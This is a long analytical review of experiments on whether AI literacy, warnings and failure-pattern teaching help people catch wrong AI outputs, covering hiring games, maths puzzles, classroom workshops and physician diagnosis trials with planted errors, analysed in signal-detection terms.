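A much larger study looked at how well people work with AI overall. The accounting and advisory firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin gave 523 of KPMG's early-career staff an AI agent and tasks that resembled their client work. The researchers first had AI agents do the work alone to set a baseline, according to *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, the university's own account of the study, published by its McCombs School of Business. IADS's *Why some junior employees work well with AI—and others don’t* reports that 50.1% of employees did better than this baseline, 25.8% did about as well, and 24.1% did worse.

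According to HR Dive, the employees who did worse than AI alone "scored just as high on critical thinking, domain knowledge, and AI literacy" as those who did better. They criticised the AI's work, but often ended up "chasing irrelevant issues or steering the AI the wrong way". In signal detection terms, this looks like a high false alarm rate.

AI literacy may still make a difference. KPMG's recruits resemble one another, and McCombs describes employees with "nearly identical knowledge and skill" getting very different results. When everyone knows about the same amount, knowledge cannot explain much of the difference between them. A call centre whose staff range from complete beginners to enthusiasts might show a stronger link between knowledge and results. The study cannot support IADS's summary that AI literacy is "necessary but insufficient", because showing that it is necessary would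 require including people who lacked it. The comparison with AI alone also measures the quality of the finished work, which depends on how people frame a problem and direct the AI as well as on the errors they catch.

### Understanding one recommendation rule

The best evidence that understanding helps comes from a hiring game in which players had to understand one particular algorithm. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked online participants to decide whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. A chart showed all participants how role and personality together determined who was a good applicant. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and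 40% of the communications applicants.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive recommendations from one of four rules, or no recommendations. The simplest rule made the best decision possible from personality type alone. A second rule, called "Complementary", left engineers out of its calculations and made the best decision for everyone else. As a result, it sometimes recommended rejecting an engineer. That advice was always wrong, and participants had enough information to see this. The other two rules sometimes gave no recommendation, so that participants would use their own judgement.

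Participants decided correctly 69.5% of the time without recommendations and 76.2% of the time with the simplest rule. With the three more complex rules, they decided correctly between 78.8% and 81.6% of the time, and accuracy was highest with the Complementary rule.

Before starting, the 961 participants who would receive recommendations answered three questions about their own rule. Of these, 585 answered all three correctly and 376 made at least one mistake. The two groups did equally well with the simplest rule, but only the group with all correct answers did even better with the complex rules.

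McLaughlin and Spiess take this as support for the view that understanding an algorithm is vital to using it well. That understanding would have to be specific to the system. A person who knows that the rule ignores engineers knows which recommendations to override, whereas someone who knows only that algorithms make mistakes does not.

A person who answers three questions about AI correctly may simply read more carefully or reason better than others. General ability can therefore create a correlation between AI knowledge and error detection even if knowing about AI doesn't help people catch errors. For example, if ability correlates at 0.6 with both knowledge and detection, that alone will produce a correlation of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) between them.

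The first group did not do better with the simplest rule, which is evidence that their advantage did not come only from being better at the game. However, anyone who followed that rule blindly would have been right 76% of the time, so ability may have made less difference there.

Other details suggest that care or ability did matter. An explanation of the rule stayed on the screen during every decision, so people who had misunderstood it could have looked again. The group that made mistakes responded to recommendations in much the same way as the other group, but less consistently, especially with sales applicants. This looks like inattention at least as much as a misunderstanding of the rule.

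Comparing rules within the group that passed is also problematic. Participants answered the questions after the researchers had assigned them a rule, and the complex rules may have been harder to understand. If so, the people who passed with a complex rule were a more select group than those who passed with the simplest one, and some of their advantage could come from differences between the people rather than from the recommendations.

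So the experiment fits the idea that system-specific knowledge helps people catch errors, but it can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of general ability. A researcher could separate them by testing participants' general reasoning and comparing people with similar scores, or by teaching the rule thoroughly to a random half of the participants. The same doubt applies to the results for the Navy trainees and the Romanian nurses, since people who do well on one multiple-choice test or careful task often do well on others.

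### Knowing AI and knowing the work

Jung and colleagues directly compared AI literacy with domain knowledge. They gave 85 people a Texas house's electricity records, loaded into ChatGPT, and asked them to find the five best ways to reduce the house's bills. They split participants into high and low groups by self-rated knowledge of home energy and, separately, of AI.

The groups differed significantly on only one of 20 measures, the share of five target appliances (such as the pool pump and the car charger) that people identified. Those with high AI literacy identified about 77%, and those with low AI literacy about 67%, a difference of roughly half an appliance. One passage in the paper reverses this result, but the reported averages and the conclusion favour high literacy. Domain knowledge made no significant difference.

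With 20 measures and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one significant result on average, so the study is weak evidence that AI literacy helps. It is also weak evidence that domain knowledge doesn't help, because the study counted things like paying the bills and feeling familiar with home energy use as domain knowledge. A heating engineer might have done much better. Participants could inspect the electricity records only through ChatGPT, so they had little chance to check its calculations.

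Jung and colleagues describe in detail three conversations that show how domain knowledge might matter. One participant, who had high AI literacy but knew little about energy, asked ChatGPT many questions without noticing that its recommendations did not match its own analysis of the data. This participant's final answers matched only 20% of the experts' solutions. Another, who rated highly on both, rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator, asked whether running the pool pump less would affect the water, and matched all of the experts' solutions. But a third, who rated low on both and wrote very little, matched 80% because ChatGPT's first suggestions happened to be good.

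Jung and colleagues also cite earlier research in which domain experts adjusted their trust to how well a system performed, while novices kept relying on it too much. A tutoring experiment complicates this finding. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise is largely praise that is specific and recognises effort. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, and the researchers arranged for 4 of every 20 labels to be wrong.

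When the tutors saw a label without an explanation, they accepted fewer of the wrong labels but also rejected more of the right ones. The values below for d' and c, the measures from the previous section, are approximate because they come from group averages.

| | Trained tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected (H) | 0.340 | 0.245 |
| Right labels rejected (F) | 0.206 | 0.134 |
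| d' | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| c | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Correct decisions | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors were no better than the laypeople at telling wrong labels from right ones, but they needed less evidence to reject a label. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, their extra rejections included more right labels than wrong ones. This made them less accurate overall, although the difference could be due to chance. With the same hit and false alarm rates, the tutors would make more correct decisions than the laypeople only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time. At the actual error rate, their approach would be better only if accepting a wrong label did at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

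Domain knowledge may still help people catch errors despite this result. Without any labels, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the laypeople 71.4%, so the tutors' training gave them no advantage at this task. Everyone had also just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have taught the laypeople most of what they needed. Researchers who find no benefit from domain knowledge should therefore show that their experts do better than other people when working alone. In Benk and Miller's word task, knowing more about the material did help.

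When people answered without seeing a label, each answer either agreed or disagreed with the label GPT-4 would have given, so the answer can count as accepting or rejecting that label unseen. Scored this way, d' was about 0.63 for the tutors and 0.67 for the laypeople, compared with 0.41 and 0.42 when the label was on the screen. In both groups, people's disagreements with GPT-4 matched its errors more closely when they had not seen its label.

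## Does teaching people how AI works help them catch errors?

Researchers can separate the effect of AI knowledge from that of general ability by teaching one group and not another. They have tried three kinds of teaching: general lessons on how AI systems work and why they fail, warnings only that the tool makes mistakes (sometimes with an error rate), and descriptions of the kinds of case a particular tool tends to get wrong. A warning applies equally to every output, so it should mainly change how readily people reject outputs. Knowing a tool's failure patterns gives people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others. The results broadly fit this, but the evidence on failure patterns is thin.

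### General lessons

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limitations and how to use it wisely, and showed screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's answer or rejected it and chose from four others.

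Overall, the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. As before, the values for d' and c are approximate.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Wrong answers rejected (H) | 0.513 | 0.441 |
| Right answers rejected (F) | 0.368 | 0.191 |
| d' | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Correct choices to accept or reject | 57% | 63% |

The students who read the full text rejected almost twice as many right answers, a statistically significant difference. The difference in how many wrong answers they accepted was not significant. So they were more suspicious, but there is no sign that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may even have been worse at it, but with so few decisions the gap in d', which measures this ability, is only a little larger than its standard error. The study also can't rule out a useful effect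 on wrong answers, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share accepted to a rise of about 13. And the comparison is not perfectly random, because Puppart and Aru dropped five students for skimming the full text, which only one group had been given.

Students who rejected a wrong answer had seldom worked out the right one. They rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right answer in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. Nineteen of the 22 correct choices came from two of the puzzles. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

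One explanation Puppart and Aru consider is that the text taught too little. Students who read it did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others, perhaps because they already knew about them. But even a student who learned a lot from it would have had the same difficulty spotting errors. In a puzzle about two clocks, one fast and one slow, ChatGPT's first step was to subtract five minutes instead of adding them. A student would have to redo the sum to find this mistake, even if they knew that a language model predicts text.

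Puppart and Aru describe two earlier experiments with better results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that a model does worse on data unlike its training data. Because the text named a kind of case to distrust, it was closer to describing a failure pattern than to teaching a general lesson. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. If people made fewer mistakes of both kinds, they must have become better at telling good outputs from bad ones, so a short general text may sometimes work.

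A longer lesson with practice also looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if needed. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to work on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

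Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. Workshop pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%). Their average d', a measure of how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). This part of the study tested whether pupils noticed a poor prompt, which is a different skill from noticing a poor answer.

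The results were better when pupils judged the chatbot's answers. After using a suggested prompt, pupils judged whether the reply was correct, and both groups were more likely to say it was when the prompt had been complete. The odds ratio for this difference was about 2.5 times as large among pupils who had attended the workshop. If the workshop had only made them more suspicious, they should have rated both kinds of reply lower, so it seems to have helped them tell the two apart. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked the chatbot a further question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others, and within the workshop group, doing so was associated with better final answers.

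Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. They did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, and relied instead on checks showing that incomplete prompts usually produced poor replies. The benefit to the pupils' final work was small, with an average mark of 11.4 out of 20 in the workshop classes and 10.3 in the others.

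General knowledge of how AI works can make people rely on it more or less. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the protocol for an experiment with programmers, cites a study in which people who read about AI handed decisions to it 14.1 percentage points more often. This was an improvement because the AI in that study mostly gave good advice, but the study provides little evidence of how the same readers would respond to bad advice.

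The programming experiment was meant to fill that gap. A coding assistant without access to a data file has to guess the names of its columns, and may write code using names that don't exist. The researchers predicted that programmers with more AI literacy would take less of this bad advice. They also expected these programmers to recover faster because they would realise that the assistant lacked information, whereas others would conclude that it was no good and ignore its next suggestion too. The researchers fixed these predictions before collecting data, and the journal Business and Information Systems Engineering lists the study's protocol among its *Registered Reports*.

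Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, report that AI-literate programmers took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". This suggests that they were better at telling bad advice from good, but also more reluctant to take advice in general. The effect may be small. According to a vendor's summary of the published article, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the sample was 542 American programmers, and advice-taking fell by 3.5% for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy. Under the protocol, participants came with whatever AI literacy they already had, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an employer taught it.

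### Warnings

A warning is easier to provide than a lesson, and a tool can display the warning every time someone opens it. Two recent sets of experiments produced conflicting results on whether warnings help.

Peters and Scharlau told some participants to remain sceptical and to review each piece of AI advice, and gave others neutral information. Across four experiments, 131 people either sorted geometric figures according to rules they had not been told, or judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real or fake. The researchers simulated the advice, which let them make it worse for part of the experiment. The sceptical instruction slightly worsened performance, although they had expected it to help people cope with the bad advice. In an account by TRR 318, the research centre that hosts the project, Peters says the instruction had "hardly any impact on the use of advice".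 On that description, it made participants neither more cautious nor better at telling good advice from bad.

People may not have needed the instruction to notice that something was wrong. TRR 318 reports that participants trusted the advice less as it deteriorated and did not fully regain their trust when it improved. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose after the decline in quality. Both could be true if trust fell while the advice was poor and partly recovered afterwards.

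Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found a benefit in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants judged whether images of tissue from imaginary patients showed a disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 images with an AI's recommendations and then 25 alone. For each participant, the AI's errors were either all false positives or all false negatives, so the researchers could see whether people kept making the same type of error without the AI.

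In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The two figures are equivalent, but people who saw the error rate followed fewer wrong recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. In the second experiment, a general message that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias people acquired. The third experiment added a group who worked without AI throughout. Even with the warning, people who had the AI made more errors than this group, so the warning undid only part of the harm.

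The two sets of results probably differ because of how well people could do each task once they stopped relying on the AI. Comparing dark and light cells is easy, and in an earlier study with a similar task, Vicente and Matute found that people did it well unaided and that the AI's errors were noticeable. Guessing the rule for sorting geometric figures or spotting a convincing fake is much harder to do without help.

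Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and a warning leads a worker to decide 20 more cases herself. The tool would have got 16 of them right. If she is right 95% of the time on her own, she will get 19 right, so the warning helps. If she is right 65% of the time, she will get only 13 right, so the same change in behaviour does harm. In the first situation, she will also look better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, although the warning has only prompted her to use an ability she already had.

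The pattern of errors also differed. Vicente and Matute's AI always erred in the same direction, so a participant who was on the lookout could learn which recommendation to distrust. Peters and Scharlau varied how often the advice was wrong, and telling participants to review everything didn't help them know when it was wrong. Vicente and Matute's measures also made a positive result more likely. Their main findings concern wrong recommendations and the bias they leave behind, which a general rise in suspicion could also reduce. Peters and Scharlau measured performance on right and wrong advice together, so participants scored worse if they rejected good advice.

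### Teaching the kinds of case a tool gets wrong

A failure pattern is worth teaching if it covers many of a tool's errors and not too many of its correct outputs. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures for this, which apply to any group of similar cases:

coverage = wrong outputs in the group / all wrong outputs

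error ratio = wrong outputs in the group / right outputs in the group

They set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning one wrong output for every two right ones, and applied it to 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each one requires. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, five skills met the threshold and together accounted for 37.6% of the errors. (The analysis set aside one skill on which accuracy was zero.)

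If a tool with a similar pattern produced 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, about 38 of the wrong outputs and at most 76 of the right ones would fall into the known groups. A worker who knew these groups would be better able to tell wrong outputs from right ones. With time to check only 114 outputs, the worker could find about 38 errors by checking these groups, but only about 11 by checking at random.

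The teaching can also help only with the errors it covers. For GPT-4o, a later model, only one skill met the threshold, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. Someone who had learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89%. As a model improves, its remaining errors may be scattered over many types of cases, and employers who update the tool will have to update the lesson too.

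Knowing a pattern is also useless unless the worker recognises that the case in front of her fits it. A 111 operator who knows that the minor-wounds script is unsafe for head injuries still has to realise that a caller who mentions a "bump" is describing one. In the example above, a worker who recognises half the cases that belong to the known groups will examine 19 errors instead of 38. If she also puts unrelated cases into those groups, she will waste checks or reject good outputs. Even when she matches a case correctly, she still needs a way to check the output, because about two out of three outputs in the group are right.

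Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating whether the model would fail. The improvement was large compared with the variation between people, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009).

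The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose in ten categories of question, fell in four and stayed the same in one. It rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics and from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The descriptions mentioned nearly all the subjects where people improved. In the subjects where they got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit.

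Poor descriptions may be partly to blame, since clearer ones ought to be easier to apply. The study reused descriptions that an earlier project had generated automatically. When Stringham and colleagues tested that project's method on known failure patterns, the descriptions it produced matched the patterns only moderately, scoring at most 3.25 out of 5. Asking a language model to describe what the failed cases had in common often worked better.

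Whether people got better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones is less clear. The published accuracy combines questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, so it can't separate better judgement from a general change in willingness to use the AI. The study had no untaught group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. In one of the ten categories that improved, the questions matched none of the taught patterns, and accuracy rose from 0% to 63%. People may have correctly inferred that none of the patterns applied, or they may just have shifted towards a different answer.

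Participants also made their choice before seeing any output. This is more like a call-centre worker deciding whether to ask a chatbot for help than a nurse whose screen already shows a sepsis alert. Stringham and colleagues measured this choice because a person may know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer the question themselves. But an employer will usually care about the final answer, and the earlier project found no improvement in the accuracy of people's final answers after the same kind of teaching with a language model. It did find an improvement when people classified images with a different kind of model.

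People who practise on a tool's mistakes do not necessarily see a pattern in them. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews, then most of them did a debugging exercise with eight more, in which they corrected the highlights and said whether the advice was right. After each review in the exercise, they were shown what they had missed. Participants then judged ten new reviews. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten, but on only four of the eight in the exercise.

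After the exercise, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The figures for cases where a participant and the AI disagreed at first show why:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 62% | 70% |

Before the exercise, people stuck to their own answers about as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, so they showed almost no ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Afterwards, they kept more of their own wrong answers and were no better at rejecting the AI's. Since the AI was better at the task than they were, relying on it less made them less accurate.

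The exercise may not have caused all of this decline. The remaining participants saw the same eight reviews without feedback, and changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. The session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, so tiredness may have contributed. Each set of ten contained only two pieces of wrong advice, too few to measure precisely how well participants resisted it.

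There are two likely reasons why the exercise didn't help. First, participants already underestimated the AI, guessing that it had been right on about six reviews in ten, and the exercise showed it being wrong half the time. Second, He and colleagues chose at random which advice in the exercise would be wrong, so participants couldn't learn from the mistakes which kinds of review to watch out for. They learned that the AI and its highlights could be wrong, which they could have learned from a short warning.

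Errors are easier to catch when the pattern behind them is visible. In the hiring game described earlier, the algorithm ignored the fact that all engineers were good applicants. Each applicant's role was on the screen, so recognising an engineer took no skill. The coding assistant's invented column names are nearly as easy to catch, because a programmer who knows about the problem can open the file and look. At work, teaching people about such failures should help most when they can see a sign of the error and have time to check it.

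### Can students and online participants stand in for workers?

The main difference between the people in these experiments and workers is how well they can do the task themselves. The Estonian students struggled with the puzzles and the online participants were worse than the AI at judging reviews, so neither group had much to gain from rejecting advice. An experienced triage nurse may do better than a tool on some kinds of patient, so a reminder to trust her own judgement could help her more than it helped these participants. Vicente and Matute invented their disease so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. Their participants could do the task because it followed a simple rule, which few clinical decisions do.

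Other differences suggest that training would help less at work than in the experiments. Puppart and Aru set no time limit and told students to get as many puzzles right as possible, whereas a call handler has a queue and may have no second source to consult. Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in many jobs, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. The experiments also tested people soon after teaching them. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, a long delay for this research, but their results are little guide to the effect of a course that staff took the previous year.

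Another problem is finding participants who will take the task seriously. Stringham and colleagues first tried online workers, but believed that only two of the six in a pilot had understood the task. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who probably know far more about AI than most hospital or call-centre staff. Participants without graduate-level training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. This is encouraging for non-experts, though each group was very small.

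Studies of students can therefore show how a lesson changes people's willingness to reject outputs, but the size of the effect, and whether it helps or harms, depend on the worker's own skill and opportunity to check. The programmers were the participants most like workers using the skills of their trade, but they received no teaching about AI. The next section describes a trial of physicians who had both professional skill and training in AI.

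## What happens when clinical staff are given wrong advice?

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions shown to half of the physicians. This group averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, while the physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial, which NEJM AI published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

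### The planted errors and the scoring

The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes for the six cases and could use ChatGPT's suggestions, conventional resources or both. Participants didn't have to look at the suggestions, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

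*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and it cited an electromyogram (a test of electrical activity in muscles) that was not in the case.

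A physician could have caught this error by recognizing that the antibodies and the daily pattern fit myasthenia gravis, or by noticing that the electromyogram did not exist. A general course on AI could prepare people to make the second check by teaching them that language models invent facts.

For each case, participants listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. A copy of the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives 18 points for the best final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and no more than 1 for each other item. If markers gave one point for the supporting findings and one for the opposing findings of each diagnosis, the maximum was 30, and the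 final diagnosis was worth 60% of the marks. A physician who wrongly settled on ALS but did everything else perfectly would have scored 40%. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the final diagnosis only 2 points. On the same reading, the maximum there was 23, and the same answers would have scored 91%. The size of the gap between the groups therefore depends a good deal on the marking scheme.

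After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 18.9 in the journal version and 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. On the final diagnosis alone, the groups scored 76.1% and 90.5%, and the gap after adjustment was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the altered cases was about 28 points overall and 37 points for the final diagnosis. The effect on physicians who read the wrong suggestions was probably larger, since some participants never consulted ChatGPT. However, a physician who caught one error may have trusted the good suggestions less and lost marks on those cases too.

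### What the trial leaves open about training

Everyone in the trial took the course. The result shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it does not show that training has no effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points. They might also have lost only 5, if the course made people keener to use ChatGPT. A researcher could find out with four groups, two of which Qazi and colleagues already had:

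| | Correct advice throughout | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in AI | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Not trained in AI | unknown | unknown |

The protection that training gives is the difference between two drops:

protection = (untrained, correct − untrained, errors) − (trained, correct − trained, errors)

Suppose the untrained groups scored 80% with correct advice and 60% with advice that contained errors. Their scores would have dropped 20 points, compared with 11.6 for the trained physicians, so training would have prevented 8.4 points of that drop. If they had scored 75% and 63.4%, the drop would have been 11.6 points with or without training. The course would then have improved people's scores but not their resistance to errors.

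A fair test of the course would have to assign physicians to it at random. Those who sign up for 20 hours of teaching on AI may like AI more than their colleagues do, which would bias a comparison with physicians who never enrolled. A hospital could train a random half of its volunteers now and the rest after the test. It could also give the second half a 20-hour course on diagnosis in the meantime, to see whether teaching on AI protects physicians from wrong advice better than the same amount of clinical teaching.

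Such a trial would need more people. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for the gap between two groups of 22. With four groups of 22, the standard error of the difference between the two drops would be about 3.5 points. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a protective effect of about 10 points. It would need about 175 physicians to detect the effect of a course that halved a 14-point drop.

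Later studies have not filled the gap. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tests an on-screen cue, again enrolled only physicians trained in AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Both groups rated the chatbot's influence higher than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Every student had attended the lecture, so this study cannot show the lecture's effect either.

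Qazi and colleagues also had no group working without AI. The gap between their groups could therefore combine two losses, because physicians given a wrong suggestion lacked the help of a right one and may also have been misled. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour did measure unaided accuracy, and it found that wrong advice can be worse than none. As Bihorac recounts, 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

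### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the drop Qazi and colleagues found resembles the general effect of wrong information on reasoning. On their view, physicians would have done about as badly if the wrong suggestions had come from a colleague or a referral letter.

Research on diagnosis without AI supports them. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* identifies gaps in knowledge and prominent but irrelevant case details as major sources of biased diagnoses. It also cites retrospective studies in which biases contributed to about three-quarters of real diagnostic errors.

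Qazi and colleagues cannot answer the objection from their data, because every wrong suggestion came from the same source. A simple test would be to show all participants the same note proposing ALS, telling some that an AI wrote it and others that a neurologist did. If performance dropped equally in both groups, the word "automation" would add little to the explanation. Without such a test, "automation bias" is a reasonable name for what happened, but it has not been established as the cause.

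An employer's choice of remedy should depend on why physicians accept wrong advice. If they trust machines more than other sources, teaching them how machines fail might reduce that extra trust. If any confident wrong statement has the same effect, they need the habit of checking a suggestion against the patient's findings, and enough medical knowledge to recognise a mismatch. Sánchez notes that missing knowledge contributes to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive bias does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. A course on AI would still be useful in cases like the invented electromyogram, since human colleagues rarely make up test results.

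### How much does right advice help?

An employer also has to weigh the harm from wrong advice against the benefit of right advice. Qazi's team measured that benefit in a separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. They trained 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan to use language models. All the physicians then had conventional resources, and a randomly chosen half also had a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored an average of 71.4% per case and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case.

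This is a large benefit, about the same size as the estimated 28-point loss on the altered cases in the other trial. If the two figures are comparable, a wrong suggestion cancelled the benefit of having ChatGPT but left physicians no worse off than they would have been alone. This is a rough guess, because the trials had different participants and may have differed in their cases and marking. Jabbour's clinicians also did fall below their unaided level.

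The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. So physicians with this training also lost marks by overlooking or rejecting good advice, or by failing to get it from the model.

According to the trial's abstract, the result underscores a "critical need for AI education". LUMS says all participants had 20 hours of training, which included recognising when the AI gets things wrong. The trial therefore measured the benefit of giving trained people access to the model, and it cannot show how much the training contributed.

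Comparing this result with an older one is not a reliable way to measure the effect of training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, which Sánchez gives as 76% with the model and 74% without it. Rodman, one of the critics of the later trial, was among the researchers. Physicians without the model scored only 42.6% in Pakistan, so those in the older study had less room to improve. The models, participants and marking also differed.

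Physicians also need something to judge the advice by, such as a citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study also looked at cases where a physician and the model disagreed at first, and separated model answers with a supporting citation from those without one. The values of d' (how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones) and c (how much evidence they need before rejecting an output) are approximate.

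| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |
| Kept a wrong answer when the model was right | 66% | 23% |
| d' | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| c | −0.91 | 0.56 |

Physicians rejected most answers that lacked a supporting citation and accepted most that had one. They applied a much lower standard to answers with citations, and also seem to have been worse at telling right from wrong among them. However, citations were not randomly assigned, and a wrong answer with a supporting citation is probably more plausible than one without, so it would be harder to catch in any case. Relying on citations makes sense if they usually accompany right answers, but it makes physicians more likely to accept wrong answers that look well supported.

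### Does clinical experience protect people?

In most of these studies, experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but not completely. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with labels that supposedly came from an AI. When the label was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

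Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper contrast among radiology residents. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, they gave 20 residents written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw one of the two, chosen at random. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

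| | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The advanced residents did equally well when the estimate was right, so they were not just more suspicious of AI. Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating fell from 5 for right estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the early-stage residents' median fell only from 4 to 3.

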